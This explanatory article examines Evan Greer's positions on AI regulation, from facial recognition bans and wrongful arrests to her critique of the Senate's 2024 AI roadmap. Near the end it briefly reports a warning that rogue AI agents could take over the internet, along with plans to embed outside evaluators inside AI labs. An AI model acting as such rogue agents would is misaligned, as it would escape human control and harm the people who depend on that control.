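# Evan Greer on AI regulation and present-day AI harms

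## Who Evan Greer is and where her views on AI are recorded

Evan Greer is an American activist, writer and musician from Boston. She directs Fight for the Future, a US digital rights campaign group that Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson founded in 2011. She thinks AI law should start from present-day harms, meaning harms caused by AI systems already in use, such as wrongful arrest, biased decisions and lost pay. She also thinks AI companies should not write the rules that bind them. Greer is an organizer, and most of her recorded statements on AI are single paragraphs for the press, issued on the day of a political event. Her position is therefore harder to determine precisely than that of someone who has written a book on the subject.

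Greer was an activist and musician before she worked on technology policy. In 2003, while in high school, she helped organize a protest against the Iraq War, and she later left Swarthmore College to play music full time. In 2014 she helped organize the Internet Slowdown, when thousands of websites showed a "loading" symbol in support of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Her last album was called *Spotify Is Surveillance*, and GBH's *Evan Greer (she/they)*, a profile by the Boston public broadcaster, links one of her music videos to a campaign against a Spotify voice-recognition patent. Her articles have appeared in outlets including the Washington Post, Time, Wired and CNN.

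Some online biographies still call Greer deputy director. Fight for the Future's own releases explain the confusion but don't settle exactly when she became director. She was deputy director by June 2018, when she commented on the end of federal net neutrality rules in *Statement on Official Date of FCC Net Neutrality Repeal* (2018). In the first week of January 2021, Fight for the Future (2021) attributed a statement to "director Evan Greer". The group called her deputy director again that April, in *First-of-its-Kind Letter Calls for Ban on Private and Corporate Use* (2021), and on May 18, in *Civil rights groups score Amazon win* (2021). By June 10, in *More than 20 civil rights groups and 10,000 supporters protest* (2021), it had returned to "Director". She probably took the title in the first half of 2021, and some later releases reused the old one. She made all her statements on AI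 policy from 2023 onward as director.

Despite Greer's title, Sarah Roth-Gaudette heads Fight for the Future. The group's *Staff* page lists her as executive director, a post she has held since 2018. According to the same page, Greer develops strategy and messaging for all the group's campaigns, deals with legislators and the press, and steers its response to crises. The group's statements on AI in her name therefore come from the person in charge of its messaging.

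### Fight for the Future and how it campaigns

The group became known within months of its founding. In January 2012 it helped organize a protest in which websites blacked out their home pages for a day to oppose the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill that opponents regarded as a threat to free speech. In an email to supporters ten years later, Fight for the Future counted more than 8 million phone calls to Congress that day. It also quoted Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, who credited its staff with suggesting the blackout. The bill failed. The group then campaigned for net neutrality, and in *Sharing our Playbook* it takes some credit for the rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, adopted in 2015.

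Campaign groups tend to be generous in accounts of their own work. *Fight for the Future and Net Neutrality* (2016), a feature in the International Journal of Communication, gives a more detached account of the group's net neutrality work from 2013 onward. It attributes the group's success partly to a good understanding of what email and social media allow a small organization to do, and describes the group as one member of a larger coalition in which Credo, Demand Progress and Free Press ran their own online campaigns.

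The methods have changed little since. A press statement gives reporters a line to quote while a story is still in the news. A petition shows how many people support a demand. In December 2019, Fight for the Future (2019) announced that it and its allies had delivered more than 75,000 petitions to Congress against government use of facial recognition. Phone calls take up a legislator's office's time, and the group's engineers maintain software for contacting Congress. A coalition letter shows that organizations with different members want the same thing.

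The group usually combines these methods, as it did for its AI Day of Action on October 2, 2023. United Musicians and Allied Workers led the event with Fight for the Future, and the Freelancers Union endorsed it. According to Fight for the Future (2023), the organizers demanded a law to stop large corporations from copyrighting works with significant AI-made elements. They chose a date two days before a Federal Trade Commission roundtable on AI and creative work. The Art Newspaper (2023) reported that the coalition had six member groups and asked their members and the public to phone or email Congress.

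In its plan for 2026, Fight for the Future reports that in 2025 it had 28 campaign pages, 19,767 calls, 83,800 actions taken, and 515 organizations and artists who signed coalition letters. Comparing those calls with the 8 million made in 2012 is unfair, because Google, Reddit and WordPress joined the 2012 protest. The gap does show how much the group then relied on large technology companies. By 2025 it was campaigning against Google, and it has to find participants elsewhere.

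Fight for the Future is a 501(c)(4) organization under US tax law, so it can lobby Congress freely, but donors cannot deduct their gifts. A sister charity, the Fight for the Future Education Fund, accepts deductible donations. The musician David Lowery, of the University of Georgia, has accused the group of being "astroturf", a front for Silicon Valley money posing as a grassroots movement. Corporate donations alone would not prove that. The group now says it has lost several major funders because of its positions, and it asks supporters for small monthly gifts.

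Two principles on Fight for the Future's mission page, *The Future is Ours*, help explain what Greer says about AI. One is to seek the policy victories that matter most to the people worst affected, whom the group identifies as communities of color, low-income people, religious minorities, dissidents and LGBTQ people. A group with that rule will look first at who is already being hurt. The other is to speak plainly, without "activist buzzwords", which accounts for some of her swearing. The group also promises to be "ruthlessly non-partisan", which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 plan's talk of resisting "the regime".

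AI is only part of the group's work. Of the six projects in its 2026 plan, one is explicitly about AI in healthcare, and another opposes license plate readers, which the group describes as AI-powered. The rest deal mainly with censorship, age checks, privacy tools and dependence on large technology companies.

### The record on AI

Greer's AI statements have a fixed form. Fight for the Future names the day's event in a sentence or two, mentions its past campaigns, and then gives one paragraph that "can be attributed to" her. Her response to a Senate plan for AI policy, in the group's *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024), is about 180 words long. Her paragraph in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), which answered company heads who were calling for a pause in AI development, is a little shorter. That leaves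 her no space to define her terms or answer an objection.

Newspapers then quote from these paragraphs. On November 1, 2023, Fight for the Future (2023) protested that the Senate majority leader had invited Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to a forum on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reported Greer's criticism of the invitation, which it said she made "in a statement". A news story that quotes Greer therefore doesn't show that the outlet interviewed her, and two outlets that quote her may be reprinting the same text.

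She has written at greater length about particular technologies, mostly before chatbots made AI major news. Her op-eds include pieces on border surveillance technology (Washington Post, February 2019), facial recognition at music festivals (BuzzFeed News, October 2019, with the guitarist Tom Morello), Facebook's algorithms (Wired, October 2020) and facial recognition in schools (NBC News, December 2020). A later interview, in Tech Policy Press' *Evan Greer Asks the Tech Accountability Movement to Draw a Line* (2024), concerns an internet summit that gave a platform to Nancy Mace, a congresswoman who was trying to bar transgender women from women's bathrooms at the Capitol. AI is not its subject. The press statements are the main source for her views on AI law between 2023 and 2026.

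The best evidence of Greer's views is what she has said or signed, including the paragraphs attributed to her. Someone else may have drafted some of those sentences, but she is responsible for them, and messaging is her job.

Statements by her colleagues are weaker evidence of Greer's views. They show the group's position, which she helps to set, but the speaker chooses the wording and emphasis. For example, Lia Holland, a campaign director, explained the AI Day of Action to The Art Newspaper. In Fight for the Future's April 2021 release on private use of facial recognition, Caitlin Seeley George, another staff member, said of the technology's dangers that "no amount of regulation can address that". Greer made a narrower point in the same release, that rules based on opt-in consent would not work. Attributing Seeley George's statement to Greer would suggest that she rejects regulation in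 general, which is nearly the opposite of what she asks for on AI.

Coalition letters are the weakest of the three as a guide to Greer's own views. Fight for the Future signed a joint AI statement published by the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, as did the Climate Justice Alliance, the Consumer Federation of America and dozens of other groups. A text with so many signers is usually a compromise, so the signature shows that Fight for the Future accepted the statement but doesn't show much about which parts Greer would have put first or left out. The exception is a letter she signs personally, such as the 2021 one in which she and other musicians asked Spotify to give up its voice-recognition patent (Fight for the Future, 2021).

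### Terms her arguments depend on

Federal preemption stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. When Congress legislates, it can set a floor and leave states free to be stricter, or it can set a ceiling that they may not exceed. A weak federal law with a ceiling may leave people in some states worse off than no federal law at all, so campaigners who want national rules often fight over the preemption clause before any other. In June 2021, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2021) joined a coalition of more than 40 groups in urging Congress to leave state and local bans on facial recognition standing in any law it passed on the subject.

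Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, arguing that industries commonly acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Greer used the idea well before the debate over AI law. In Fight for the Future's *The Senate must confirm FCC and FTC nominees* (2021), she described agencies like the FCC as "essentially captured by the industries they are supposed to be overseeing" and wanted an end to the "revolving door" between regulators and firms. The FCC has a long record of decisions to inspect. The United States has no comparable agency for AI, so a charge of capture there has to be about whom Congress invites and whose wishes end up in the text of its laws. That is harder to prove, since legislators may have given a company what it wanted but would have done the same anyway.

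An open model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers it acquired in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Greer uses the term "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, decided in 2024 that an open source AI system must also come with its code and detailed information about its training data. Greer does not draw this distinction in her statements on AI, so it seems safest to read her as defending downloadable models in general.

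### The division of 2023

In 2023, people who were alarmed by AI disagreed publicly about which dangers to focus on. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a much-cited 2021 critique of large language models, responded within days. They wrote that "harms from so-called AI are real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices.

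The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, stated the opposing view most plainly in May, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This concern is usually called existential risk, the possibility that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

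Gebru and her co-authors regarded the catastrophe scenarios as fantasy, while the signers in May thought them likely enough to plan for. The two sides also disagreed about how legislators should use their limited time. Because company heads were among the signers, critics suspected that talk of extinction served to draw attention away from products already on sale. The other side replied that nobody can wait for a record of victims when the danger is extinction, and that a government can deal with both problems at once.

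Greer's words do not put her squarely on either side of the quarrel. She was stressing present harm two years before it began, when Fight for the Future (2021) quoted her in July 2021 as saying that facial recognition "has already gotten innocent people arrested and jailed", but she went on to ask how long it would be before the technology got someone killed. The sentence that looks most like taking a side, about "the most immediate harms to the most marginalized people", appears in Fight for the Future's May 2024 release, but in the group's closing lines and not in the paragraph attributed to her. In September 2026 she asked for companies to answer for harm "already done, while also preventing future harm", and described unregulated AI as a threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". She mentioned people using AI to kill each other and swarms of AI agents doing immense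 harm as two ways this could happen, but did not elaborate on either. The phrase "if not humanity itself" is hedged, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that existential risk is a fantasy.

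## The harms Greer puts first and the remedies she backs

Greer has campaigned against facial recognition for longer than against any other use of AI, and she wants it banned. Her group opened its campaign for a federal ban in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. She has said less about discrimination outside policing and about lost pay, and her colleagues have often spoken for the group on those issues.

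### From a face search to an arrest

Facial recognition software reduces a photo of a face to a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train it on pairs of photos, adjusting it until pictures of the same person score high and pictures of different people score low. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored face. Police compare a picture, often a frame from a security camera, with a gallery that may hold millions of mugshots or driver's license photos. The software returns the photos that score above a chosen cutoff. A higher cutoff produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

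The errors are now rare when the photographs are good. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests commercial systems. In March 2026 the best one missed about one true match in 500 when comparing pairs of mugshots, at a cutoff that allowed one false match in a million. The best mugshot system missed about one in 30 when the gallery held visa photos and the new picture came from a kiosk. Security footage is harder still, and researchers lack the large labeled collections they would need to measure how much harder.

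Even a tiny error rate can produce several false matches in a large gallery. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of ten million photos would return about ten innocent people. This is a rough estimate because some search software does not compare pairs one at a time, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. The innocent people returned will look like the suspect, which makes the mistake hard for a witness to catch.

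The American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives the lawyers' account of the August 2024 arrest of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search on grainy pictures of a man suspected of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's, and it returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked Dillon's photo from a line-up, and police obtained a warrant based only on the match and the line-up. The line-up added little evidence because it placed a lookalike among random strangers. Police did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had called the suspect a "regular", while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

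The ACLU counted 15 such wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March, but the higher figure is better supported because Yu and Wessler, two ACLU staff members, list 14 people by name with the place and month of each arrest. Yu and Wessler found that tainted line-ups contributed to at least seven of the arrests. In another case, detectives only compared two photos and thought they showed the same woman. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

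Press reports in September 2026 followed up earlier cases. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reported a suit by Angela Lipps, who is on Yu and Wessler's list. She had also spent six months in jail, over a crime in North Dakota. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, blamed poor detective work as well as faulty use of the software for a Jacksonville arrest, apparently one the ACLU had mentioned in June. The true total is probably higher than 15, because defendants who never learn of a face search cannot challenge it. The ACLU accuses the Maryland police of hiding the search in their case from the court.

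### Why Greer wants a ban

Greer rejects the better rules that many critics of facial recognition want in response to bad police work. She gave her fullest reasons in Fight for the Future's *Facial recognition is doing harm right now* (2021), where she called the technology "more like nuclear or biological weapons than it is like alcohol and cigarettes". Governments regulate alcohol and tolerate some harm from it, but she thinks nobody should have facial recognition. She had drawn the same comparison two years earlier, when Fight for the Future (2019) launched its campaign, and added that the dangers "far outweigh any potential benefits".

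Her argument applies even when the software works correctly. Common Dreams (2019) quoted her as saying that people understand it is dangerous "when it works and when it doesn't". When it works, police can identify everyone at a demonstration, and better accuracy would make that easier. In 2021 she pointed out that six federal agencies had used it to identify people protesting racist policing and the murder of George Floyd.

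She also distrusts the people who propose standards. In a BuzzFeed News op-ed excerpted in Kalbag's *Don't Regulate Facial Recognition. Ban It*, Greer named Microsoft and Amazon as companies helping to build a "surveillance dystopia". When Kamala Harris proposed "regulations and protections" as a presidential candidate, Greer asked in Fight for the Future's *Kamala Harris repeats Silicon Valley and law enforcement talking points* (2019) for a ban "or at the very least a moratorium". She fears that light rules would let companies keep selling while legislators believed they had solved the problem. She will accept a moratorium as a first step, and in 2021 she backed the Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which she said would stop government use immediately and leave time for debate.

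The wrongful arrests partly support her position. Many police departments had told officers that a match was not grounds for arrest, but officers arrested people anyway. Stricter rules look more promising. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, the city's officers can no longer seek a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. Indiana has a similar law. Such a rule would have blocked the warrant for Dillon. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends strict limits on use, but it left mass surveillance out of its study. Standards could probably prevent many false arrests, so the case for a ban depends mainly on what governments and companies can do with correct matches.

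The facial recognition ban Greer backs would cover private use as well. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have barred police from using the technology. Erie County, New York, banned businesses from using it in May 2026, after a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*). Some institutions yielded to pressure without a law. Fight for the Future reported in *Congress needs to stop messing around and ban facial recognition* (2020) that 50 universities had confirmed they would not use it on campus.

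Lia Holland restated the position in Fight for the Future's *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026), asking for a ban on facial recognition by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), by state and city governments, and by businesses in places open to the public. People could still unlock their phones with their faces under such a ban.

### Spotify's patent on listening to speech

In 2021 Greer applied the same reasoning to a system that nobody was known to be using. Spotify had received a US patent that January on a way to recommend music based on the sound of a person's voice. According to Wallace's *No One Has Seen A Punk Album Quite Like This*, the system would infer the listener's age, gender, accent and emotional state from intonation, stress and rhythm, and use background noise to tell whether they were on a bus or at school.

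Fight for the Future launched the campaign in April with *Musicians and digital rights activists launch campaign targeting Spotify over surveillance patent* (2021). Greer objected both to the eavesdropping and to the guesses about listeners. In a statement published by Access Now, an international digital rights group, she called inferring people's taste from their accent or their gender from their voice "racist, transphobic, and just plain creepy". Greer, who is trans, told Wallace that trans people's voices are "highly politicized".

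Spotify replied that it had "never implemented the technology" and had no plans to, and that companies often patent things they don't intend to build. Greer answered that plans can change. More than 180 musicians and organizations then asked Spotify to promise never to use, license, sell or monetize the invention. The demand was clever because a patent owner can stop others from using an invention. If Spotify had kept both the patent and the promise, it would have kept the method out of everyone's products in the United States until the patent expired.

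Spotify let the two-week deadline pass, which Greer called "completely unacceptable" in a statement from Fight for the Future (2021). The timeline on Access Now's *Dear Spotify* ends with a letter to the company's biggest investors that November. Spotify seems never to have made the promise or built the system. But it had denied any such plan from the start, so nobody can say whether the campaign made a difference.

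### License plates at Lowe's and Home Depot

Much of the group's surveillance work in 2026 concerned cars. Flock Safety, a Georgia-based company, has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) explains that the cameras photograph passing cars and software records the plate, make, color and details such as bumper stickers. Police can search the results by plate number or by a phrase such as "red pick up truck". Flock deletes the data after seven days by default, but police can export it first.

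Retailers use the cameras too. Koebler (2025), in *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras*, used public records to show that the two chains were sharing their data with police. Fight for the Future says police and immigration agents use Flock's system for racial profiling, immigration raids and investigations of abortion care. Shoppers' data may reach immigration agents indirectly, through local police. The NYC Comptroller's *Letter to Lowe’s Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* warned of this risk but did not show that ICE had used a particular shopper's data from Lowe's.

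The group's remedy here is to embarrass retailers over their contracts with Flock. In spring 2026, 40 organizations wrote to Lowe's asking it to drop the company. Protesters gathered at a San Francisco Lowe's in May, on the day of the chain's shareholder meeting, and in Wilmington, in its home state of North Carolina, in August. Fight for the Future then helped organize an open letter from online creators to Lowe's and Home Depot. Tech Times UK's *Influencers With 46M Followers Want Home Depot, Lowe's to Drop Flock* (2026) reported 56 signers in September. In November, Fight for the Future's *New Scorecard* (2026) listed nine of ten large retailers as users of plate readers, with Lowe's and Home Depot still among them.

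Other targets have changed course. Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, backed out of a partnership with Flock in early 2026. In August the group cited a count by the nonprofit Secure Justice of more than 130 cities that had paused or ended Flock contracts, and in November it cited a Secure Justice count of more than 500. Neither release explains the increase, so the second figure warrants some caution.

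Fight for the Future's quoted spokesperson on Flock is Reem Suleiman, a campaign director, not Greer. The campaign's participants want different things. In the group's *Lowe’s Home Improvement gets shunned in home state* (2026), Mark Spencer Williams, a local organizer, accepted the store's right to put up a camera but objected to its giving a state agency access without a warrant. A warrant requirement might satisfy him, but the group wants Lowe's to drop Flock altogether.

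### The argument that these tools solve crimes

Police and shops respond that facial recognition and license plate readers help them catch criminals. The Federation of American Scientists reports that facial recognition led to 2,878 arrests in the New York police's first five years of using it, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Police credit Flock with finding stolen cars and abducted children, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that retailers say their plate readers help fight theft. Police Chief Magazine's *Banning Facial Recognition Is Not the Answer* criticized the early city bans. Virginia's legislature passed one of the strictest bans in the country in 2021 and soon voted to lift it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Regulate facial recognition, don’t ban it* argued that Virginia had wrongly treated a ban and unchecked use as the only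 choices.

These figures show that the tools are useful, but not how useful. An arrest is not a conviction, and the New York total includes an unknown number of suspects detectives would have found anyway. Opponents usually reply that fewer than 1 percent of the cars that plate readers scan have any connection to wrongdoing, a figure from the ACLU's *Get The Flock Out*. This is weaker evidence against the tools than it seems, because a search tool can have a very low hit rate and still find the right car. The figure does show that nearly all the people whose movements go into the database have done nothing wrong. The ACLU also says that Flock's readers get the state wrong on one plate in ten, which is more relevant to whether police can trust a hit.

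Dillon's case is awkward for both sides. A face search led police to him. A plate reader search found no trace of his car near the McDonald's, but police left this evidence in his favor out of their warrant application.

Fifteen known wrongful arrests nationwide, compared with thousands of arrests in one city, would not by themselves justify a ban, even if the true number is several times higher. Greer's case is stronger if one shares her view that a searchable record of where everyone has been endangers political freedom no matter who holds it. She has never denied that the tools catch some criminals, but she thinks the harms outweigh this benefit, and crime statistics alone can't determine whether they do.

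### Discrimination

Greer's main example of discriminatory AI is again facial recognition. In NIST's tests, false matches among the ten best systems in March 2025 were on average about 23 times as common for West African faces as for Eastern European ones, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Those ratios may overstate the gap in practice, because photos from different countries also differ in lighting and labeling. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that his company finds a racial gap of about 1.5 times.

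Greer said in 2021 that "even if the algorithms improve," facial recognition "will still be racist and discriminatory." Rite Aid's use of the technology shows how that could be true. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain used it to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in stores in disproportionately non-white neighborhoods. Staff confronted customers over false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Even software with equal error rates for every race would have put more Black and Asian shoppers under suspicion because of where the company installed it. Federal regulators barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, but the ban did not apply to its competitors.

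Housing algorithms often harm applicants by scoring them. In 2021 a Massachusetts property manager turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, after a tenant-screening company, SafeRent Solutions, gave her a low score. In the class action *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, she and other renters argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which guaranteed much of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated its method.

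Greer does not appear to have cited the case. Her best-known statement on housing is about facial recognition. In July 2019, when members of Congress proposed banning it from federally funded public housing, Fight for the Future (2019) quoted her as calling this "an excellent start" toward banning it everywhere. Facial recognition could harm tenants in a different way, by locking out those it fails to recognize, and NIST notes that poor lighting makes such failures more likely for dark-skinned people. A ban on face scanning would not have helped Louis. Someone in her position needs a right to see and challenge the score, or an outside test of the scoring method. Greer has not argued for either in nearly as much detail as she gives to facial recognition.

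### Lost pay and the AI Day of Action

Greer complained that the Schumer roadmap, the Senate's 2024 plan for AI policy, neglected workers, policing and immigration. Greer's group had made its most specific proposal on pay in October 2023, when it used the AI Day of Action to demand limits on corporate copyright in works made partly with AI. The group's quoted spokesperson was Holland, not Greer.

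Many artists work "for hire", which means the company paying them owns the copyright from the start. Hyperallergic's *Artists Call on Congress to Stop Corporations From Copyrighting AI Art* reported that the Copyright Office already refused to register works made entirely by AI, and that a federal court had recently upheld the requirement that a work have a human author. The organizers worried about works made partly by AI and partly by people. Holland described studios that wanted AI to write a script and a writer to clean it up for less money, with enough human input to secure a copyright. Holland called this "human-washing", according to PetaPixel's *Day of Action Urges Congress to Ban Companies Copyrighting AI Works*.

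An invented example shows how the law was supposed to change a publisher's financial calculation. A large publisher could pay human illustrators $100,000 for the pictures in a children's book, or spend $20,000 on an AI system and one illustrator to retouch the images. The example assumes that this retouching is enough to get a copyright today. The book would earn $300,000 with copyright but $150,000 without it, because rivals could reprint it.

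| Invented example | Cost | Profit today | Profit under the proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human illustrators | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| AI with retouching | $20,000 | $280,000 | $130,000 |

Today the publisher earns more by using AI, which saves it $80,000. Under the proposed law, using AI would also cost it $150,000 in lost copyright, so it would earn more by hiring people. The law works whenever losing the copyright costs more than AI saves.

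Losing the copyright often won't deter a company from using AI in place of an artist. Few people would want to copy a poster for next month's sale, so a shop that loses the copyright in it loses little and still saves the artist's fee. A company could also hide its use of AI, or buy finished work from a small studio that the law doesn't cover, unless Congress made the law apply even after the copyright changes hands. Someone would also have to define "significant". Greer recorded *Spotify Is Surveillance* at home with the automated drummer in Apple's GarageBand. If a large label had commissioned that album, it might have lost the copyright even though a human musician wrote and sang the songs.

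Fight for the Future's *Music and human rights leaders to hold Monday AI Day Of Action* noted that the Hollywood writers' union had just won limits on AI through a strike, but that most working artists have no union to do the same for them. That was the best argument for asking Congress to act, but Congress does not appear to have taken up the demand. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that existing law was adequate. It kept a test based on how much a human contributed, regardless of the owner's size, so a large corporation can still hold copyright in the human-made parts of a partly AI-generated work.

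## Why Greer opposes rules written by AI companies

Greer has never set out her case against company-written AI rules in one place. This summary combines her statements from 2023 to 2026. She argues that AI companies get better access to lawmakers than the people their products hurt, so the rules reflect what the companies want. In her view, these rules leave out present-day harms because dealing with them would cost the companies money, and the requirements that remain are expensive enough to shut out smaller rivals and developers of open models.

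Greer had already made the first three steps of this argument in November 2023, when Clearview AI's chief executive attended a Senate forum on AI. Fight for the Future quoted Greer comparing this to "inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". She wanted Congress to deal with the harm AI was doing "right now" in policing, workplaces, healthcare, housing and education, starting with laws that would put companies like Clearview out of business.

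The fourth step depends on fixed costs. Suppose a government license costs $5 million a year in testing and legal work. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and half of revenue for a startup that takes in $10 million. Volunteers who give a model away would have no revenue to cover it. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported licensing for makers of large, cutting-edge models, according to the New York Times article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

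The third and fourth steps are hard to fix together. In *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, West, of the AI Now Institute, pointed out that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation, for example by limiting them to models above "a particular threshold". That limit excluded everything OpenAI was already selling. But a threshold also spares small developers. If Congress regulated every AI product instead, it would address present-day harms but impose the heaviest burden on the smallest firms. Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by regulating uses. For example, a ban on face scanning in shops affects a small developer only if it sells face scanning. Greer's demands on surveillance take this form, although she hasn't offered them as an answer to the problem.

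### The Schumer roadmap

The Schumer roadmap came from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The 31-page roadmap advises Senate committees on what to consider and has no legal force. On the day it came out, Fight for the Future quoted Greer as saying it "reads like it was written by Sam Altman and Big Tech lobbyists".

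Greer called the Senate roadmap "pathetic" on discrimination and civil rights. The senators did write that existing civil rights and consumer laws must apply to AI, and that regulators should have access to the information they need to enforce them. They also supported a strong federal privacy law and suggested that committees consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior. On bias, however, they only acknowledged that "some have concerns" and encouraged committees to explore how AI affects different groups, "both positively and negatively". In *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". Greer's complaint is fair, though harshly worded.

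She was also right that the plan had "almost nothing meaningful" on policing and immigration. It contains no mention of facial recognition. Its main passage on law enforcement is a recommendation that agencies use more data analysis against drug trafficking, and its only immigration proposal is to make it easier for skilled technical workers to come to the United States.

Her complaint about "worker's rights" is accurate if the phrase means enforceable rights. The roadmap has a section on the workforce, in which the senators wanted employers and developers to consult unions, and backed retraining and a bill to measure how automation affects jobs. These measures would help workers adjust to AI without giving them any power to refuse it. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reported that Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, had asked for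 a ban on abusive workplace surveillance and a right to appeal an AI system's decision to a human. Neither is in the workforce section.

Greer overstated her case on spending. She accused the senators of pouring taxes into AI for "military, defense, and private sector profiteering". The roadmap's one large figure, at least $32 billion a year, is for non-defense work. Much of it would go through public bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and the priorities include research on privacy and on making AI systems explainable. The senators listed military projects separately, including autonomous systems and tools for operating weapons, and gave no total for them. Companies would gain from some of the spending, especially on chips. But according to the senators' summary, everyone at the second forum supported the $32 billion target, and the guests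 included the president of the NAACP and the director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute.

Greer said the document contained "no serious discussion of open source". Its only item on the subject is a suggestion that committees study the effects of releasing models openly or keeping them closed. She took this as proof of "a strong bias toward Big Tech dominance", but that doesn't follow. The senators proposed no restriction on open models and wanted to fund a national pool of computing power and data for researchers who lack their own.

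Greer's comparison with Altman is even weaker if she meant it literally, because the senators' plan doesn't include the license he had asked for. The senators only wanted committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. She probably meant that a plan with a large research budget and few binding rules would still suit most AI companies. That shows that the senators and the industry wanted similar things, but not that the industry got its way by lobbying.

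### Who attended the Senate forums

Greer's best evidence of corporate influence would be the guest lists for the nine closed forums that Schumer's group held between September and December 2023. She said "companies like Clearview AI, Microsoft, and Amazon got far more air time" than human rights groups and AI policy experts.

If air time means seats, the lists in the roadmap contradict her. Clearview had one guest at one forum. Microsoft had five current employees across four forums, and its former chief executive Bill Gates attended the first. Amazon had nobody. At least ten civil rights and civil liberties organizations had seats, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Color of Change and the National Fair Housing Alliance, as did well-known policy researchers such as Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan. Fight for the Future is not on any of the lists.

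Seat counts are a poor measure of speaking time, and there is no public transcript. Greer was probably right about Clearview that afternoon, though. Several people in the room told Miller that the company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, spoke a notable amount. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the same forum, said she ran out of time before she could raise bias in banking again.

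The balance also varied from one forum to the next. Miller counted 108 guests at the first six, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which included unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum, which got the most publicity, were public figures from well-known technology companies. The last forum, on national security, had 21 guests but only two civil society groups and one union. The official list for the first session includes the heads of the AFL-CIO and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, contrary to Lazzaro's (2023) claim in *2023’s most pleasant surprise* that only powerful tech executives had been invited. Mike Capps of the AI company Howso, a guest at a later forum, told Lazzaro that by the end "there were a lot of folks who do real work".

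Greer's complaint therefore fits the opening and closing forums better than the series as a whole. Civil rights groups did attend, and the senators still produced a plan with few protections. This weakens the first step of her argument, because it suggests that wider access wouldn't have been enough to change the result.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Greer returned to the subject when company heads began asking for restraint themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that these calls came within nine hours on Saturday, September 12. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier",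 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

Fight for the Future's release says they called for a "pause" (its quotation marks), but they wanted development to slow, not stop. Senator Bernie Sanders was the one pushing for a forced pause. Under Amodei's plan, which Huamani (2026) details in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, outside evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops so that they could watch safety work from the inside, and governments would help companies coordinate. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to letting the evaluators in. OpenAI had said days earlier that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements.

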